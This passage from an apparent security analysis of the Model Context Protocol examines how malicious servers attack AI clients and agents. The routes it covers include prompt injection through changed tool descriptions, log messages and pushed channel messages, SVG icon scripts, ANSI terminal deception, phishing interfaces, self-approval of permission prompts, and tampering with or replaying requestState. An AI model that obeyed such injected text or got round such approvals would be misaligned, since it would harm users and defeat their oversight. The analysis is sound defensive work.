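A malicious server supplies the whole HTML page, so it doesn't need to inject anything. The page can include a password field, a company logo and a "Sign in" button. This makes it more powerful for phishing than an elicitation form, which has no password field.

Features that improve the look of legitimate interfaces would also help an attacker build a fake one. The host can pass its colours and fonts to the interface so that the two match. The server can ask the host not to draw a border around the interface, and the interface can request the full screen. Salomon and colleagues recognise phishing as a threat and write that hosts should clearly mark the edges of an interface. However, they write "should" in lower case, not in the capitals that mark a formal recommendation, and a host that follows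 a server's request for no border might leave the edges unmarked.

Links from an interface also have weaker rules than links in URL mode, which need the user's consent. For `ui/open-link`, the specification only recommends that the host open the address in the user's browser or a new tab. A server could therefore avoid the consent screen by putting its link in an interface, unless the host applied the stricter rules to both.

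### Scripts in icons

Even a client without MCP Apps may display images from a server. Revision 2025-11-25 allows servers to supply icons for themselves and their tools, including icons in SVG, an image format that can contain scripts. Billières, the researcher behind the phantom task attack, describes how a server could exploit this in *MCP SVG Icon Injection*, published under the name Belt. A malicious server supplies an icon that looks normal but contains a script, which runs as soon as the icon appears if the client displays it carelessly. A client may load icons when it connects, before the user has called any tool.

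Belt tested three clients:

- A simple browser client, built for the test, inserted the icon's code directly into its page, and the script ran.
- Cursor, a widely used code editor, connected to the server and loaded its tools, but its own protections blocked the script.
- A desktop client, also built for the test, gave web content access to the operating system. The script ran a command on the computer while the client continued to look normal.

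Belt deliberately gave the desktop client insecure settings, though he points to a community tool that also used them. The tests therefore show what a badly built client would allow, not that a popular client is vulnerable.

Revision 2025-11-25 requires clients to reject icon addresses that begin with `javascript:`. Clients SHOULD also take precautions with SVG files, but cleaning icons before displaying them is optional (MAY). A developer needs a good reason to set aside a SHOULD, so Belt's claim that a client which skips the cleaning still complies fully is slightly too strong.

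Anthropic closed Belt's report as "Informative". It replied that the optional wording was intentional, because some clients connect only to trusted servers, and that each client's developers should choose the right level of protection. The basic fix, which takes little work, is to load the SVG through an ordinary image element instead of inserting its code into the page. The browser then displays the picture without running the script.

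## What can notifications, logs and folder lists do?

The notification that a server's tool list has changed doesn't identify the tool or contain any text for the model to obey. But the client usually reacts to it, and any harm comes from that reaction.

### What clients do with each notification

| Notification | Contents | Typical reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list changed | No details | Fetch the list again and give the model the new tools |
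| Prompt list changed | No details | Fetch the list again and update the menu |
| Resource list changed | No details | Fetch the list again |
| Resource updated | The resource's address | Read the resource again |
| Progress | How far a job has got, with an optional message | Show a progress bar or status line |
| Log message | A severity level and any data the server chooses | Show it in a panel, save it or ignore it |

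Not every client reacts this way. *MCP*, a feature request on the forum of the code editor Cursor, reported that Cursor's command-line version ignored changes to the tool list until the user restarted the session. This made legitimate servers less convenient to use, but it also kept a hostile server from adding tools during a conversation.

### A notice that brings in new text

Suppose a weather server first offers harmless tools, then notifies the client that its tool list has changed. The client fetches the new list, in which one description contains an instruction for the model. A filter that inspected only notifications would miss the hostile text, because it arrives in the reply to the client's request. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that the protocol doesn't require fresh consent, so the server could even rewrite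 a tool the user has already approved.

A resource update works similarly. If the user attached a document earlier and the client rereads it after each update, the server can replace a clean version with a hostile one. In both cases the server chooses when to act, for example just after a tool call suggests that the user is working on payroll data.

In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) identified a danger in the opposite case, where the notice never arrives. They checked the official MCP libraries for ten programming languages against the specification. The Python library had a function for announcing a changed tool list, but adding a tool didn't trigger it. A malicious server could therefore change its tool descriptions without alerting the client. The protocol's security team acknowledged the report and agreed that sending the notice was good practice.

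Fixing this reported flaw would mainly help honest operators, because a malicious one can leave out the notice whatever the library does. The client also has to fetch the list again before the new text can reach the model. Yang and colleagues write that the changed description comes back when the client calls the tool, but an ordinary tool call returns only a result.

Revision 2026-07-28 gives a server another way to prompt a new fetch. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, each list now comes with a suggested lifetime, so a server could set a short one and wait for the client to fetch the list again. The attack through a notice or a short lifetime is inferred here only from how the protocol works.

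### A flood of messages

*When MCP Servers Attack* argues that a malicious tool could flood the client with log, progress and change notifications, or send very large ones that strain the client's processing and storage. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of MCP attacks and defences, also lists this kind of attack.

Change notifications require especially little effort from the attacker, because a message of a few dozen bytes can make the client request, download and process a long list. A client could limit the work by fetching the list once for several notifications.

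A flood of notifications uses tokens only if something from it reaches the model. A changed tool list does reach the model, and it can also defeat caching, as a hostile tool loop can. The changelog advises servers to return their tools in a consistent order, partly to preserve caching, but a malicious server could change one word in a description before every turn. If the tool list comes before the conversation in the model's input, each change would prevent the conversation from being read from the cache. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, reading a conversation of 100,000 tokens would then cost $0.80 instead of $0.02. This attack, too, has been argued but not demonstrated.

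The firmer evidence comes from flaws in client libraries, which a server can exploit without sending a flood of notifications. DevGuard's *GHSA-7m52-jw36-44r3* (2026), a security advisory, describes one in versions 0.5.0 to 0.7.1 of the official PHP library. The client stores incoming data until it receives a marker for the end of a message. A server that never sends the marker can fill the client's memory until the program crashes. The advisory rates the severity at 8.7 out of 10.

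The official Ruby library had a similar flaw before version 0.23.0, according to Snyk's *Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling Affecting mcp package* (2026). On connections to local programs, where each message ends with a new line, the library didn't limit the length of a line. Counting notifications wouldn't stop either attack, because the client never receives a complete message to count, so it also needs a limit on message size.

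Yang and colleagues also reported that the Python library gave users no way to limit pings, the messages each side sends to check that the other is still there. The maintainers accepted the report but gave it a lower priority than several of the team's other findings. Revision 2026-07-28 removed pings.

The Model Context Protocol specification has little guidance on message floods. Revision 2025-11-25 recommends that both client and server limit the rate of progress notifications, and it makes a similar recommendation for logging. The new rules for change notifications set no rate limit.

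### Log and progress text

Unlike change notices, log messages and the optional message in a progress notification can carry hostile text themselves. If the client puts this text in a panel for developers, it never reaches the model. The Model Context Protocol's proposal to deprecate logging accordingly described its security implications as "minimal".

Some software passes notifications to the model. The source file *logging.rs* in mcp_host, a library for building servers, describes its log messages as "visible to the LLM", but whether they are depends on the client. *An Underrated Feature of MCP Servers* describes an attempt to make CleverChatty, an open-source assistant, pass incoming notifications to the model, which reasons about them and responds. The developer found no established way to tell the model that a notification differs from a message typed by the user.

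In such a client, a log entry could work as a prompt injection. The user might not be watching, since a notification can arrive during a long job. Neither source tests an attack, so this risk is still theoretical.

Text can also deceive the user through a terminal, the text window in which many coding assistants run, because terminals act on control codes hidden in the text they display. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) demonstrates this with text from tools. In one example, a tool's output contains instructions for adding a backdoor to the user's software, followed by codes that clear the screen. Blank lines then make it look as if a long output had scrolled past. In another, a link displays the address of a legitimate service but opens a phishing site.

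The demonstration doesn't cover log or progress notifications. The same codes should work there if a client prints the text unchanged, and developers who remove them from tool output could easily forget to remove them from the log display.

### Asking for notifications

Revision 2026-07-28 gives clients more control over what they receive. To get change notifications, a client now has to send a `subscriptions/listen` request. This one asks about changes to the tool list and to one file:

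```json
{
  "method": "subscriptions/listen",
  "params": {
    "notifications": {
      "toolsListChanged": true,
      "resourceSubscriptions": ["file:///minutes/today.md"]
    }
  }
}
```

*Subscriptions* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires the server to first acknowledge the client's request and list the notification types it will send. It forbids the server from sending any type the client didn't ask for. Every notification on the stream carries the ID of the client's request, and the client can cancel the subscription at any time. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025), the proposal behind this design, allowed only notifications on the stream, so a server can't use it to send a sampling prompt or a form.

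A malicious server can ignore these rules, but the client can now discard any change notification that lacks the ID of an open subscription or has a type the client didn't request. The rules tell clients on local connections to match notifications to subscriptions by ID, but don't explicitly tell them to discard any that don't match.

Log messages need separate permission for each request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), the client states in its request the least severe level it wants, such as "warning". The server may then send messages at that level or above, but only as part of its response to that request and before the final result. If the client states no level, the server MUST NOT send any log messages for that request.

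Earlier revisions let the client set one log level for the whole session. In the official PHP library, the server sent warnings and more serious messages even before the client set a level, according to Model Context Protocol's *Client communication*. Progress notifications are optional in both old and new revisions, and the client opts in by attaching a token to a request.

These controls cover the type and timing of notifications, but not their content. A client that asks to be notified of tool changes still fetches whatever the server has written, and one that asks for warnings can receive a hostile warning. The controls also don't protect connections that use older protocol revisions. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for the Python library, subscriptions require revision 2026-07-28, while connections on earlier revisions still deliver change notifications through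 the client's general message handler.

Servers can also define their own notifications. The PHP library sends these without filtering them, so the client's choices about standard notifications don't apply to them. How the client handles a custom notification depends on whether it recognises the type.

### Messages pushed into a running session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, recognises one such type as part of *channels*, a feature still in preview that lets an MCP server push a message into an open session. The model acts on the message without the user typing anything. A developer can use this to send the assistant instructions from a phone through Telegram, or to have it investigate when an automated test fails.

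This is the reaction that CleverChatty's developer was trying to build, except that the model receives each message inside a tag naming the server. Claude Code takes that name from the user's configuration, not from the message. The tag distinguishes the message from what the user types, but it can't guarantee that the model will treat the message with more suspicion.

One set of controls decides which servers may push messages:

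- The server must declare that it is a channel.
- It must appear on a list approved by Anthropic or, where an administrator has supplied one, by the user's organisation.
- The user must name it when starting the session. Installing the server is not enough.
- On Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation must first switch the feature on.

Developers can bypass the approved list to test their own channels, but only after Claude Code shows a full-screen warning. They can't bypass it in sessions that run without a person present, where Claude Code couldn't show that warning.

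An approved server can also restrict who may send messages through it. The Telegram and Discord channels accept messages only from senders on the user's list. To join the list, a person messages the bot and receives a code, which the user must approve in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Channels reference* warns developers that a channel without such a check is "a prompt injection vector". It also tells them to check the sender's identity rather than the chat room's, since otherwise any member of an approved group could instruct the assistant.

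The server performs this second check, so the check protects against outsiders but not against the server's operator. It also doesn't ensure that the text an approved sender passes on is trustworthy. For example, the sender might forward an error report written by a stranger.

A channel can also register to relay permission prompts. When the assistant tries to run a command that needs approval, Claude Code sends the request to the server, which forwards it to the user's phone. The user replies with "yes" or "no" and a five-letter code, and Claude Code accepts the reply only if the code matches an open request. The user can also answer in the terminal, and Claude Code uses whichever answer arrives first.

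An approved sender can use the channel both to tell the assistant to run a command and to approve that command. A malicious server wouldn't need a sender, because it receives the code and returns the answer itself. It could push an instruction into the session and approve the resulting action before the user looked at the screen. Anthropic's controls on which servers may act as channels therefore matter more against this attack than the sender list. The attack is inferred from the documented design, and Anthropic's documentation doesn't report any case of it.

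CodeBuddy's *Channels reference* describes the same extension, with the same advice on checking senders, in a second coding assistant, CodeBuddy Code.

Channels fit poorly with revision 2026-07-28, in which clients request the notifications they want. Claude Code's newer client software doesn't register channel servers that use this revision.

### What a folder list reveals

With roots, information flows the other way. The server asks which folders matter, and the client replies with their addresses and, optionally, a display name for each. Suppose Alice's client returns this address:

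`file:///home/alice/clients/northwind-merger`

The server now has Alice's username and evidence that she may be working on a merger involving a company called Northwind. A remote server can get this information even if it cannot open any files. A malicious server on Alice's computer can also use it to narrow its search for valuable documents.

Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) states that clients SHOULD ask the user before sharing the list of folders, called roots. Clients MUST share only roots "with appropriate permissions" and check their addresses for tricks that would lead outside the intended folder.

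### Why roots are not a boundary

The rules describe roots as "informational guidance" and state that servers SHOULD respect them, but that the protocol doesn't enforce this. A server running under Alice's account can normally open any file she can, including her private keys, even if the file is outside the folders her client listed. Only the operating system or a sandbox around the server can prevent that.

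The same rules make this easy to misunderstand, because they suggest a menu in which users select the folders "the server should have access to". Alice might pick one project and reasonably conclude that the server can't access anything else. She might then install a server she would otherwise have rejected.

A server's developer can make the opposite mistake by using roots to decide what a caller may read. The client supplies the list of roots, so on a shared server, a hostile client could name a folder that belongs to another user. The server needs its own record of each user's permissions and should use roots only to narrow a search within the folders that user may read.

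Even a non-malicious server on Alice's own computer can apply the list incorrectly. If it checks only whether a path begins with `/home/alice/app`, it will also accept `/home/alice/app-secrets`. A path containing `..`, which means "go up one folder", can also lead outside the root, as can a shortcut inside the folder that points elsewhere. A prompt injection could then make the model request a file that Alice never meant to share, and the server would return it because the path passed its check.

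A server can also rely on an outdated list of roots. Clients could previously notify servers when the roots changed, but revision 2026-07-28 removed that notification. If Alice closes the merger project, a server that saved the list may keep searching that folder until it requests the list again.

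## What do multi round-trip requests prevent?

Before revision 2026-07-28, a server could request a folder list, a completion or the user's input even when the client had not sent it a request. The new revision prevents this by requiring every such request to be part of a response to the client. However, a malicious server can still make these requests during any tool call, and honest servers now have to protect data they used to keep internal.

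### Requests out of nowhere

Up to revision 2025-11-25, a server reached over the web could send requests over two kinds of *stream* (a connection that stays open for further messages). One kind belonged to a client's request, such as a tool call. The other was a general stream that the client could open without making a specific request.

The rules were that the server's messages on the first stream SHOULD relate to the client's request, while those on the second SHOULD be unrelated to any request in progress. A server could therefore show a form to someone who hadn't used it all day. The phantom task attack relied on this kind of open connection.

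SEP-2260, a Model Context Protocol proposal, closed this gap by requiring every sampling, elicitation and roots request to belong to a request from the client. The security reason for this was that the client then knows what the information is for and can better decide whether to provide it. For example, a form asking for a region makes sense while the user is creating a database. If the same form appeared unprompted, neither the client nor the user would have any context for judging it.

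The proposal describes a scan of GitHub that found only one implementation breaking the new rule, a contrived example by the proposal's own author. Honest developers therefore had to change almost nothing to comply. The scan is weak evidence about attackers, who have no reason to publish their servers. Unsolicited requests may also have been slightly more common than the scan suggests, because the proposal includes advice for developers who send a sign-in link as soon as a client connects.

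SEP-2260 acknowledged that the message format didn't enforce the connection between the two requests. A second proposal, SEP-2322, built it into the format.

### Cheaper servers

The main motive for SEP-2322 was the cost of running servers. The proposal, *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026), describes a service that runs many copies of its server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. Copy A receives a tool call, sends the user a question and waits. The answer arrives as a separate message, which the load balancer may send to copy B. The operator then needs either a shared database to connect the answer with the waiting call, or routing that always sends a client to the same copy. Copy A must also stay in memory until the user answers, which could take days or never happen.

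Roth and colleagues wanted any copy of the server to be able to handle any message using only that message's contents. The proposal's short security section covers only a risk that the new design creates.

According to the proposal, few remote servers used elicitation or sampling, because the old method was awkward to run. Supabase, for example, told the Model Context Protocol project that it couldn't easily support elicitation before the change. If the new method leads more honest servers to send forms and links, users will get used to them, and a malicious form or link may stand out less.

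### Call, question, retry

Roth and colleagues give the example of a bug tracker that requires a reason before anyone can mark a bug as resolved. If the reason is "Duplicate", the tracker also needs the number of the original bug. The new pattern handles this as follows:

1. The client calls the tool to mark bug 4522 as resolved.
2. The server returns a result marked "input required", with a form asking for the reason. This ends the first request.
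3. The user chooses "Duplicate".
4. The client calls the tool again with the same inputs, a new request ID and the user's answer.
5. The server returns a second "input required" result. It contains a form asking for the original bug's number, along with a `requestState` string that records the first answer.
6. The user enters 4301. The client calls the tool a third time, attaching this answer and an exact copy of the string.
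7. The server reads "Duplicate" from the string and 4301 from the new answer, and updates the bug.

The server needs the string because each retry carries only the latest answers. Without it, a copy of the server that hadn't handled the earlier steps wouldn't have the user's reason for closing the bug.

A server may return an "input required" result for only three client requests: `tools/call`, `prompts/get` (which fetches a prompt template) and `resources/read`. It must not return one when a client asks for its list of tools, for example. Under the current rules, in the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, a server also must not ask for a feature the client hasn't declared. Clients now declare their features with every request, so a client could offer elicitation for one tool call and withhold it for the next.

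### What a malicious server can still do

The new pattern gives servers no proper channel for unsolicited requests, but the client has to enforce this. The official TypeScript client drops old-style requests on connections that use the new revision, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. Shortly before the final release, the guide for the C# library, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests (MRTR)*, still described an exception that let servers on the user's own machine send old-style requests under the new revision and have the client handle them.

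Many connections also still use older revisions. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) probed a random sample of 1,000 servers from the official registry in October 2026 and again in November. The largest group showed support only for the older protocol. In a stricter comparison of 386 servers, only ten showed support for the new revision in November after not showing it in October.

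Even on a new connection, a malicious server can wait for a tool call and then ask for anything the client supports. The rules require the server's request to be tied to a call, but not to be relevant to it. A weather server can respond to a request for tomorrow's forecast by asking for an employee number in a form. The timing might even help the attacker, because the form appears just after the user has asked for something.

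In announcing the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) promised that a user is "never prompted out of nowhere" and that every elicitation traces back to something the user or their agent started. Because the agent's actions count, a server can still choose when to prompt a user who has done nothing. Suppose a client watches a shared document and rereads it whenever the server reports a change. The server can report a change at any time and answer the client's `resources/read` request with a form. The rules allow this, but nobody appears to have tested it.

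The current rules also allow the server to ask again on each retry and "repeatedly prompt the user" until it has the information it needs. But it can now ask again only if the client retries, and the client is free to stop, whereas under the old design a server could send one question after another during a single open call.

The official Ruby, TypeScript and Python clients stop after ten rounds by default, according to the Model Context Protocol client guide *Multi-Round-Trip Results*. Each round's result can still contain several requests, and the rules set no maximum, so a server could send a hundred forms at once. The count also starts over if the model responds to a failed call by calling the tool again.

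### The server's notes in the client's hands

In the bug tracker example, the server needs to keep the user's first answer, which it could store in its own memory under the old design. Now the answer passes through the client, which the server doesn't control. A hostile client can use the string that carries the answer to attack the server or its other users, whereas most attacks on these features run in the opposite direction.

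*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a server that asks for confirmation before deleting three files. The server's `requestState` string contains a step number and the list of files in a form that anyone can read and edit. A hostile client changes the step number to skip the confirmation and replaces the three files in the list with a different file. Changing the list is more serious, because a hostile client could get past the confirmation anyway by answering "yes" without showing it to anyone.

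The Model Context Protocol's release candidate announcement used almost the same unprotected string. Its example showed a request to delete three files, with a step number and the file names in base64, which anyone can decode. The example in the final rules shows a placeholder for a protected string instead.

Under those rules, a server MUST treat a returned `requestState` as if an attacker had written it. If the string influences permissions, access to data or the application's decisions, the server MUST also protect it against changes. It can do this with a *seal*, a code computed from the string's contents and a secret key. A client without the key can't produce a valid seal for altered contents. Some methods also encrypt the contents so the client can't read them.

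### A voucher worth £20

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to redeem a £20 shop voucher. At 10:00, the shop's server checks the voucher and asks her to confirm that she wants to add the money to her account. It puts this information in `requestState` and seals it:

```json
{
  "user": "alice",
  "expires": "10:10",
  "request": "<digest of redeem_voucher and the voucher code>",
  "voucherChecked": true,
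  "amount": 20
}
```

The digest is a short fingerprint of the original request, so a different tool or voucher code would produce a different digest. When the string comes back, the server checks the seal, the logged-in user, the time and the digest.

| What the server receives | Check that fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's string, with £20 changed to £200 | Seal | Rejected |
| Alice's string, sent from Bob's login | User | Rejected |
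| Alice's string, attached to another voucher code | Digest | Rejected |
| Alice's string, sent at 10:12 | Expiry | Rejected |
| Alice's completed retry, sent again at 10:05 | None | Accepted |

In the last row, Alice resends a retry that has already worked, changing only the request ID. The string is genuine, belongs to her, hasn't expired and matches the request. If the server relies on `voucherChecked` and adds the money, then until 10:10 she can collect another £20 each time she repeats the message.

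A shorter time limit would leave her fewer chances but wouldn't solve the problem. According to the rules, these checks don't guarantee single use, so the server must enforce it separately wherever it matters. The shop needs to record in its own database that Alice has spent the voucher, and check that record when it adds the money. Körbächer notes that this brings back some stored data, but only for the operations that need it.

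Alice could also resend the string with a different answer to the form. The digest can't cover her answer, because the server creates the string before she answers. Suppose the server asked for a PIN and counted her wrong guesses inside `requestState`. After a wrong guess, she could resend the first string, where the count was still zero, and guess again. To prevent this, the server would have to keep the count itself.

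### Protection in the official libraries

The official Python library carries out the checks in the table. Its source file, Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, checks the seal, expiry (ten minutes by default), original request and user. Every failure produces the same error message, so an attacker can't tell which check failed. The file contains no check for single use.

The user check works only if the library has the user's identity. On a server without authentication, there are no identities to compare, so Bob could use Alice's string to redeem her voucher. The same can happen if a separate system handles logins before requests reach the library, unless the developer passes the user's identity to the library.

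The table shows what three official libraries do for a server's developer. The Python details come from Model Context Protocol's Python guide, *Multi-round-trip requests*, and the Ruby details come from its Ruby server guide, *Multi-Round-Trip Results*.

| Library | Protection by default | What the protection does |
|---|---|---|
| Python, standard server | On | Encrypts the string; checks expiry, request and user, if known |
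| Python, low-level server | Off | The same, once the developer adds it |
| TypeScript | Off | Seals the string but leaves it readable; has settings for expiry and binding |
| Ruby | Off | Encrypts the string; checks expiry and request |

By default in Python, each running copy of the server creates its own key, so a retry that reaches a different copy fails. The protection therefore works without set-up only on a single copy. Roth and colleagues designed the pattern for large deployments, which have to give all their copies a shared key.

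An example of postponing work in the C# guide stores a step number in readable base64 and uses whatever number comes back. Changing the number would do little harm there, but a developer could copy the code into a tool where changing it would do serious harm.

The protocol's requirements also changed between the proposal and the final rules. The proposal only recommended encryption where tampering was a concern, but it required servers to tie any user-specific data to that user. The final rules require protection against tampering wherever it could do real damage, but only recommend including the user's identity, the expiry time and the original request in the protected data. A server could therefore protect its strings against tampering, leave out the user's identity and still comply if its developers had a good reason.

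### Has the burden moved to developers?

Shortly before the final release, Zavodchik and colleagues at Akamai warned about "cross-agent workflow hijacking". If a server uses predictable tracking identifiers or doesn't properly check the state it gets back, an attacker could take over another user's unfinished task, read another agent's information or trigger actions in another customer's account. They objected that the specification tells developers to verify this data but sets no specific standard for doing so.

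That objection is partly right. The final rules name suitable kinds of protection and list what the string should contain, but each developer still chooses the format, the keys and the time limit. Zavodchik and colleagues go too far in writing that the client practically has full control over a task's state. If the server has sealed the string, a client can return it, withhold it or send it twice, but can't rewrite it. Guessing is mainly a danger when the server sends a short, unsealed record number instead of the data itself.

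Kale (2026) argues more broadly in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and "endpoints", the computers on which people run their assistants. Pik (2026) made a similar case in May for the security company Backslash in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, and warned that an attacker could edit `requestState` to change a payment's amount or recipient.

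Kale and Pik worry most about identifiers that pass through the conversation, such as the shopping cart numbers that servers now use in place of sessions. An attacker could use prompt injection to read one of these or replace it with their own. The model doesn't need to see `requestState`, because the client software returns it. Körbächer cautions that some applications may still copy it into logs or the conversation, where anyone who found it could use it if there were no user check.

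Developers do have a new job, since unfinished work that once stayed in a server's memory now travels through the client. But the old protocol enforced less than this argument implies. Pik describes the old session IDs as tied to a user and checked centrally by the protocol, but session security depended on each library, as the flaws in the official Python library and oatpp-mcp showed. Pik also treats roots as an enforced limit on file access, although the protocol never enforced them.

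The specification also gives developers more guidance than Kale's and Pik's accounts suggest. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) presents a system for running agents that allows each approval to be used only once and ties it to the user and the original request. The paper notes that the protocol already requires some of these protections and recommends the others.

Pik concludes that companies need security software on their employees' computers, which is what Backslash sells. Such software might catch a fake sign-in form, but it can't check `requestState` because the protocol's rules forbid clients from inspecting the string, and only the server has the key needed to detect changes.

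## Do clients support these features and enforce the rules?

A server can exploit a feature only if the client supports it. The client's developers decide how much of each request the user sees.

### Which clients support which features

Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients* is the official list of applications that connect to MCP servers. The community maintains this undated list. All 113 entries support tools, but 53 list none of the features below.

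| Feature | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | 47 | 42% |
| Prompts | 43 | 38% |
| Sampling | 17 | 15% |
| Elicitation | 16 | 14% |
| Server instructions | 11 | 10% |
| MCP Apps | 10 | 9% |
| Roots | 9 | 8% |

The counts include two clients with partial support for sampling and one with partial support for resources. A hobby project also counts as much as ChatGPT, so the next table shows ten well-known clients from the list. A dash means the list doesn't mention the feature for that client.

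| Client | Sampling | Elicitation | Roots | Prompts | Resources | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Claude.ai | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Claude Desktop | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Codex | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Continue | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
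| Gemini CLI | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| goose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VS Code with GitHub Copilot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only two of the ten support sampling: Visual Studio Code (VS Code) and goose, an open-source agent. Unit 42's hidden story would therefore fail in Cursor or Claude Desktop, although a hostile tool result could still work there. The list matches a feature request on Cursor's forum, *MCP Sampling Support*, in which a user complained that VS Code already had sampling and Cursor did not.

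Five of the ten support elicitation, so more of these clients could show a hostile form than could run a hostile sampling prompt.

A client marked "yes" may still have important limits. According to goose's *MCP Elicitation*, goose supports form mode, so a server cannot send it a link through elicitation. VS Code's entry is harder to interpret because the editor has two *harnesses*, the components that run an agent's session. The older Local harness uses the editor's own MCP client, while the Copilot harness uses software that VS Code shares with GitHub's other Copilot products.

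VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* describes narrower support in the Copilot harness. Users can't pick a server's prompt templates from the editor's menu, and the harness uses resources mainly to supply MCP Apps. Developers who rely on roots have to check what each connection provides. VS Code plans to remove the Local harness in February 2027, so some of the support that the official list shows for VS Code may soon end.

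### What users approve

*The Complete MCP Experience* (Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt, 2025) announced on 12 June 2025 that VS Code now supported the whole specification, including sampling. VS Code's release notes from the same day, *May 2025 (version 1.101)* (2025), called sampling experimental. The editor asked the user to confirm a server's first sampling request. The user could also choose which models the server could use and view a log of its requests.

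This approval gives a server access to models for more than one prompt. A malicious code summariser could send an ordinary prompt first, gain approval and add its hidden story to the second. The log might reveal the story, but only after the user had paid for it. The specification recommends letting users read and edit each prompt before it runs, which confirming only the first request doesn't allow.

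The Copilot harness also uses approval per server, according to VS Code. In Autopilot, a mode for unattended work, the server must already have that approval, so prompts from a server the user approved earlier might run while nobody is watching. Model restrictions set in the Local harness, such as limiting a server to a cheap model, don't carry over to Copilot sessions either.

GitHub's Copilot CLI added support for sampling in version 1.0.13-0. The release note, *npm @github/copilot 1.0.13-0*, mentions a new review prompt. Awesome Copilot's *Understanding MCP Servers* says this prompt explains what the server is requesting and lets the user approve or reject it. It adds that the user must approve every request, so a server can't silently use up their quota.

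That differs from VS Code's per-server approval, even though both products run on the same Copilot software. The two products may present approvals differently, or one of the guides may be out of date. The difference affects the risk of quota theft, because a remembered approval would let a server keep using the user's quota without further approval.

goose has the most permissive documented behaviour of the three. In goose's *MCP Sampling Extensions*, sampling is on by default, and any server that uses it automatically gets access to the model that goose is using. The guide describes goose processing the request and returning the answer, with no approval step in between.

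| Client | Approval described | Review of the completion before the server gets it |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code, Local harness | First request from each server | None described |
| VS Code, Copilot harness | Per server | None described |
| Copilot CLI | Every request | None described |
| goose | None | None described |

The last column matters most for data theft. According to Awesome Copilot, the completion goes straight to the server once the user approves the request.

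None of these guides explains which server name the user sees. VS Code organises its approvals and its log by server, so it must have some way to identify each one.

### Stricter handling of forms and interfaces

VS Code documents tighter limits on elicitation than on sampling. Copilot sessions can display both forms and links, but only during an active turn, while the assistant is working. VS Code declines the request if no turn is active, and cancels it in Autopilot.

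The first of these limits blocks unsolicited forms, which older revisions of the protocol allowed. A client can get this protection before servers adopt revision 2026-07-28 by refusing unsolicited requests on connections that use older revisions.

Clients also display requests differently. goose puts the form inside the chat and marks required fields with an asterisk, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows the request in its terminal interface. It is unclear from these descriptions whether a user would recognise a hostile question.

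VS Code places more restrictions on interfaces than the MCP Apps extension requires. When an interface sends a message to the conversation, VS Code puts the text in the chat box, and the user must send it. A hostile weather panel could therefore request a summary of the user's email only if the user pressed Enter on the visible message. Information that the interface supplies for later turns appears as an attachment, so the user is more likely to notice it.

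VS Code also does not allow interfaces to display full-screen or access the camera, microphone or location, but it does let them write to the clipboard. It labels the integration experimental, so these limits could change.

### Three hosts with no warning label

Maloyan and Namiot found no indicator in Claude Desktop 1.2.3, Cursor 0.44 or Continue 0.9 that sampling messages come from a server. They concluded that users can't tell a server's prompts from their own.

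Their paper doesn't report whether those versions supported sampling. The official list shows no sampling support for any of the three, and the forum request backs this up for Cursor. A host could have supported sampling and later dropped it, but neither source suggests this.

If the tested versions lacked sampling, the hosts had nothing to label because no server prompt could run. The table would then show only that three popular applications hadn't built a sampling interface, not that an application with sampling conceals where a prompt comes from.

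It would also mean Maloyan and Namiot measured their 67.2% success rate for sampling attacks in some other client. They write that they instrumented clients to record the protocol's messages, but don't identify the client that ran the sampling prompts.

Their wider complaint has some merit, because the specification doesn't require hosts to label a server's messages. But a host that followed the recommendation to show users each prompt would normally make clear that the user hadn't written it. VS Code had supported sampling since June 2025, so testing it would have been more informative than testing any of the three hosts in the table.

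### Handlers that answer without a person

Many developers build clients with one of the official libraries, which do much of the work of answering a server's requests. The developer registers a *handler*, a function that the library calls when a certain kind of request arrives. Sampling, elicitation and roots can each have their own handler.

When an "input required" result arrives under revision 2026-07-28, the library can pass each of the server's requests to the matching handler and retry the tool call with the handlers' answers. It can do this several times before returning a result to the rest of the application, and nobody reviews the requests or answers unless a handler prompts them to.

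The Model Context Protocol guide to the C# library describes a sampling handler as typically "forwarding it to an LLM". In simplified code, such a handler needs only one line of work:

```python
async def handle_sampling(request):
    return await model.complete(request.messages)
```

A client with this handler supports sampling and shows the user nothing. To provide both recommended reviews, the developer has to add them:

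```python
async def handle_sampling(request):
    prompt = await user.review(request.messages)
    completion = await model.complete(prompt)
    return await user.review(completion)
```

The second version looks almost as short, but implementing `user.review` takes a good deal of work. The developer has to build a screen that shows long prompts, lets the user edit them and handles a refusal. A developer who writes the first version to test a new client might never replace it.

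An honest server can't confirm that the user saw the prompt, even if its privacy policy relies on this, because it receives a completion in the same format either way. Forms have the same problem. The mcp-use sample code described earlier accepts a form's default values without showing the form to anyone, and the server receives an ordinary "accept".

A client may also support a feature only because the library it was built with does. According to Model Context Protocol's *Support for MCP client features*, a client built with the official Go library always has the capability to announce changes to its roots. A client can therefore declare this capability even if its developer never considered which folders to share.

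### Why the project deprecated sampling

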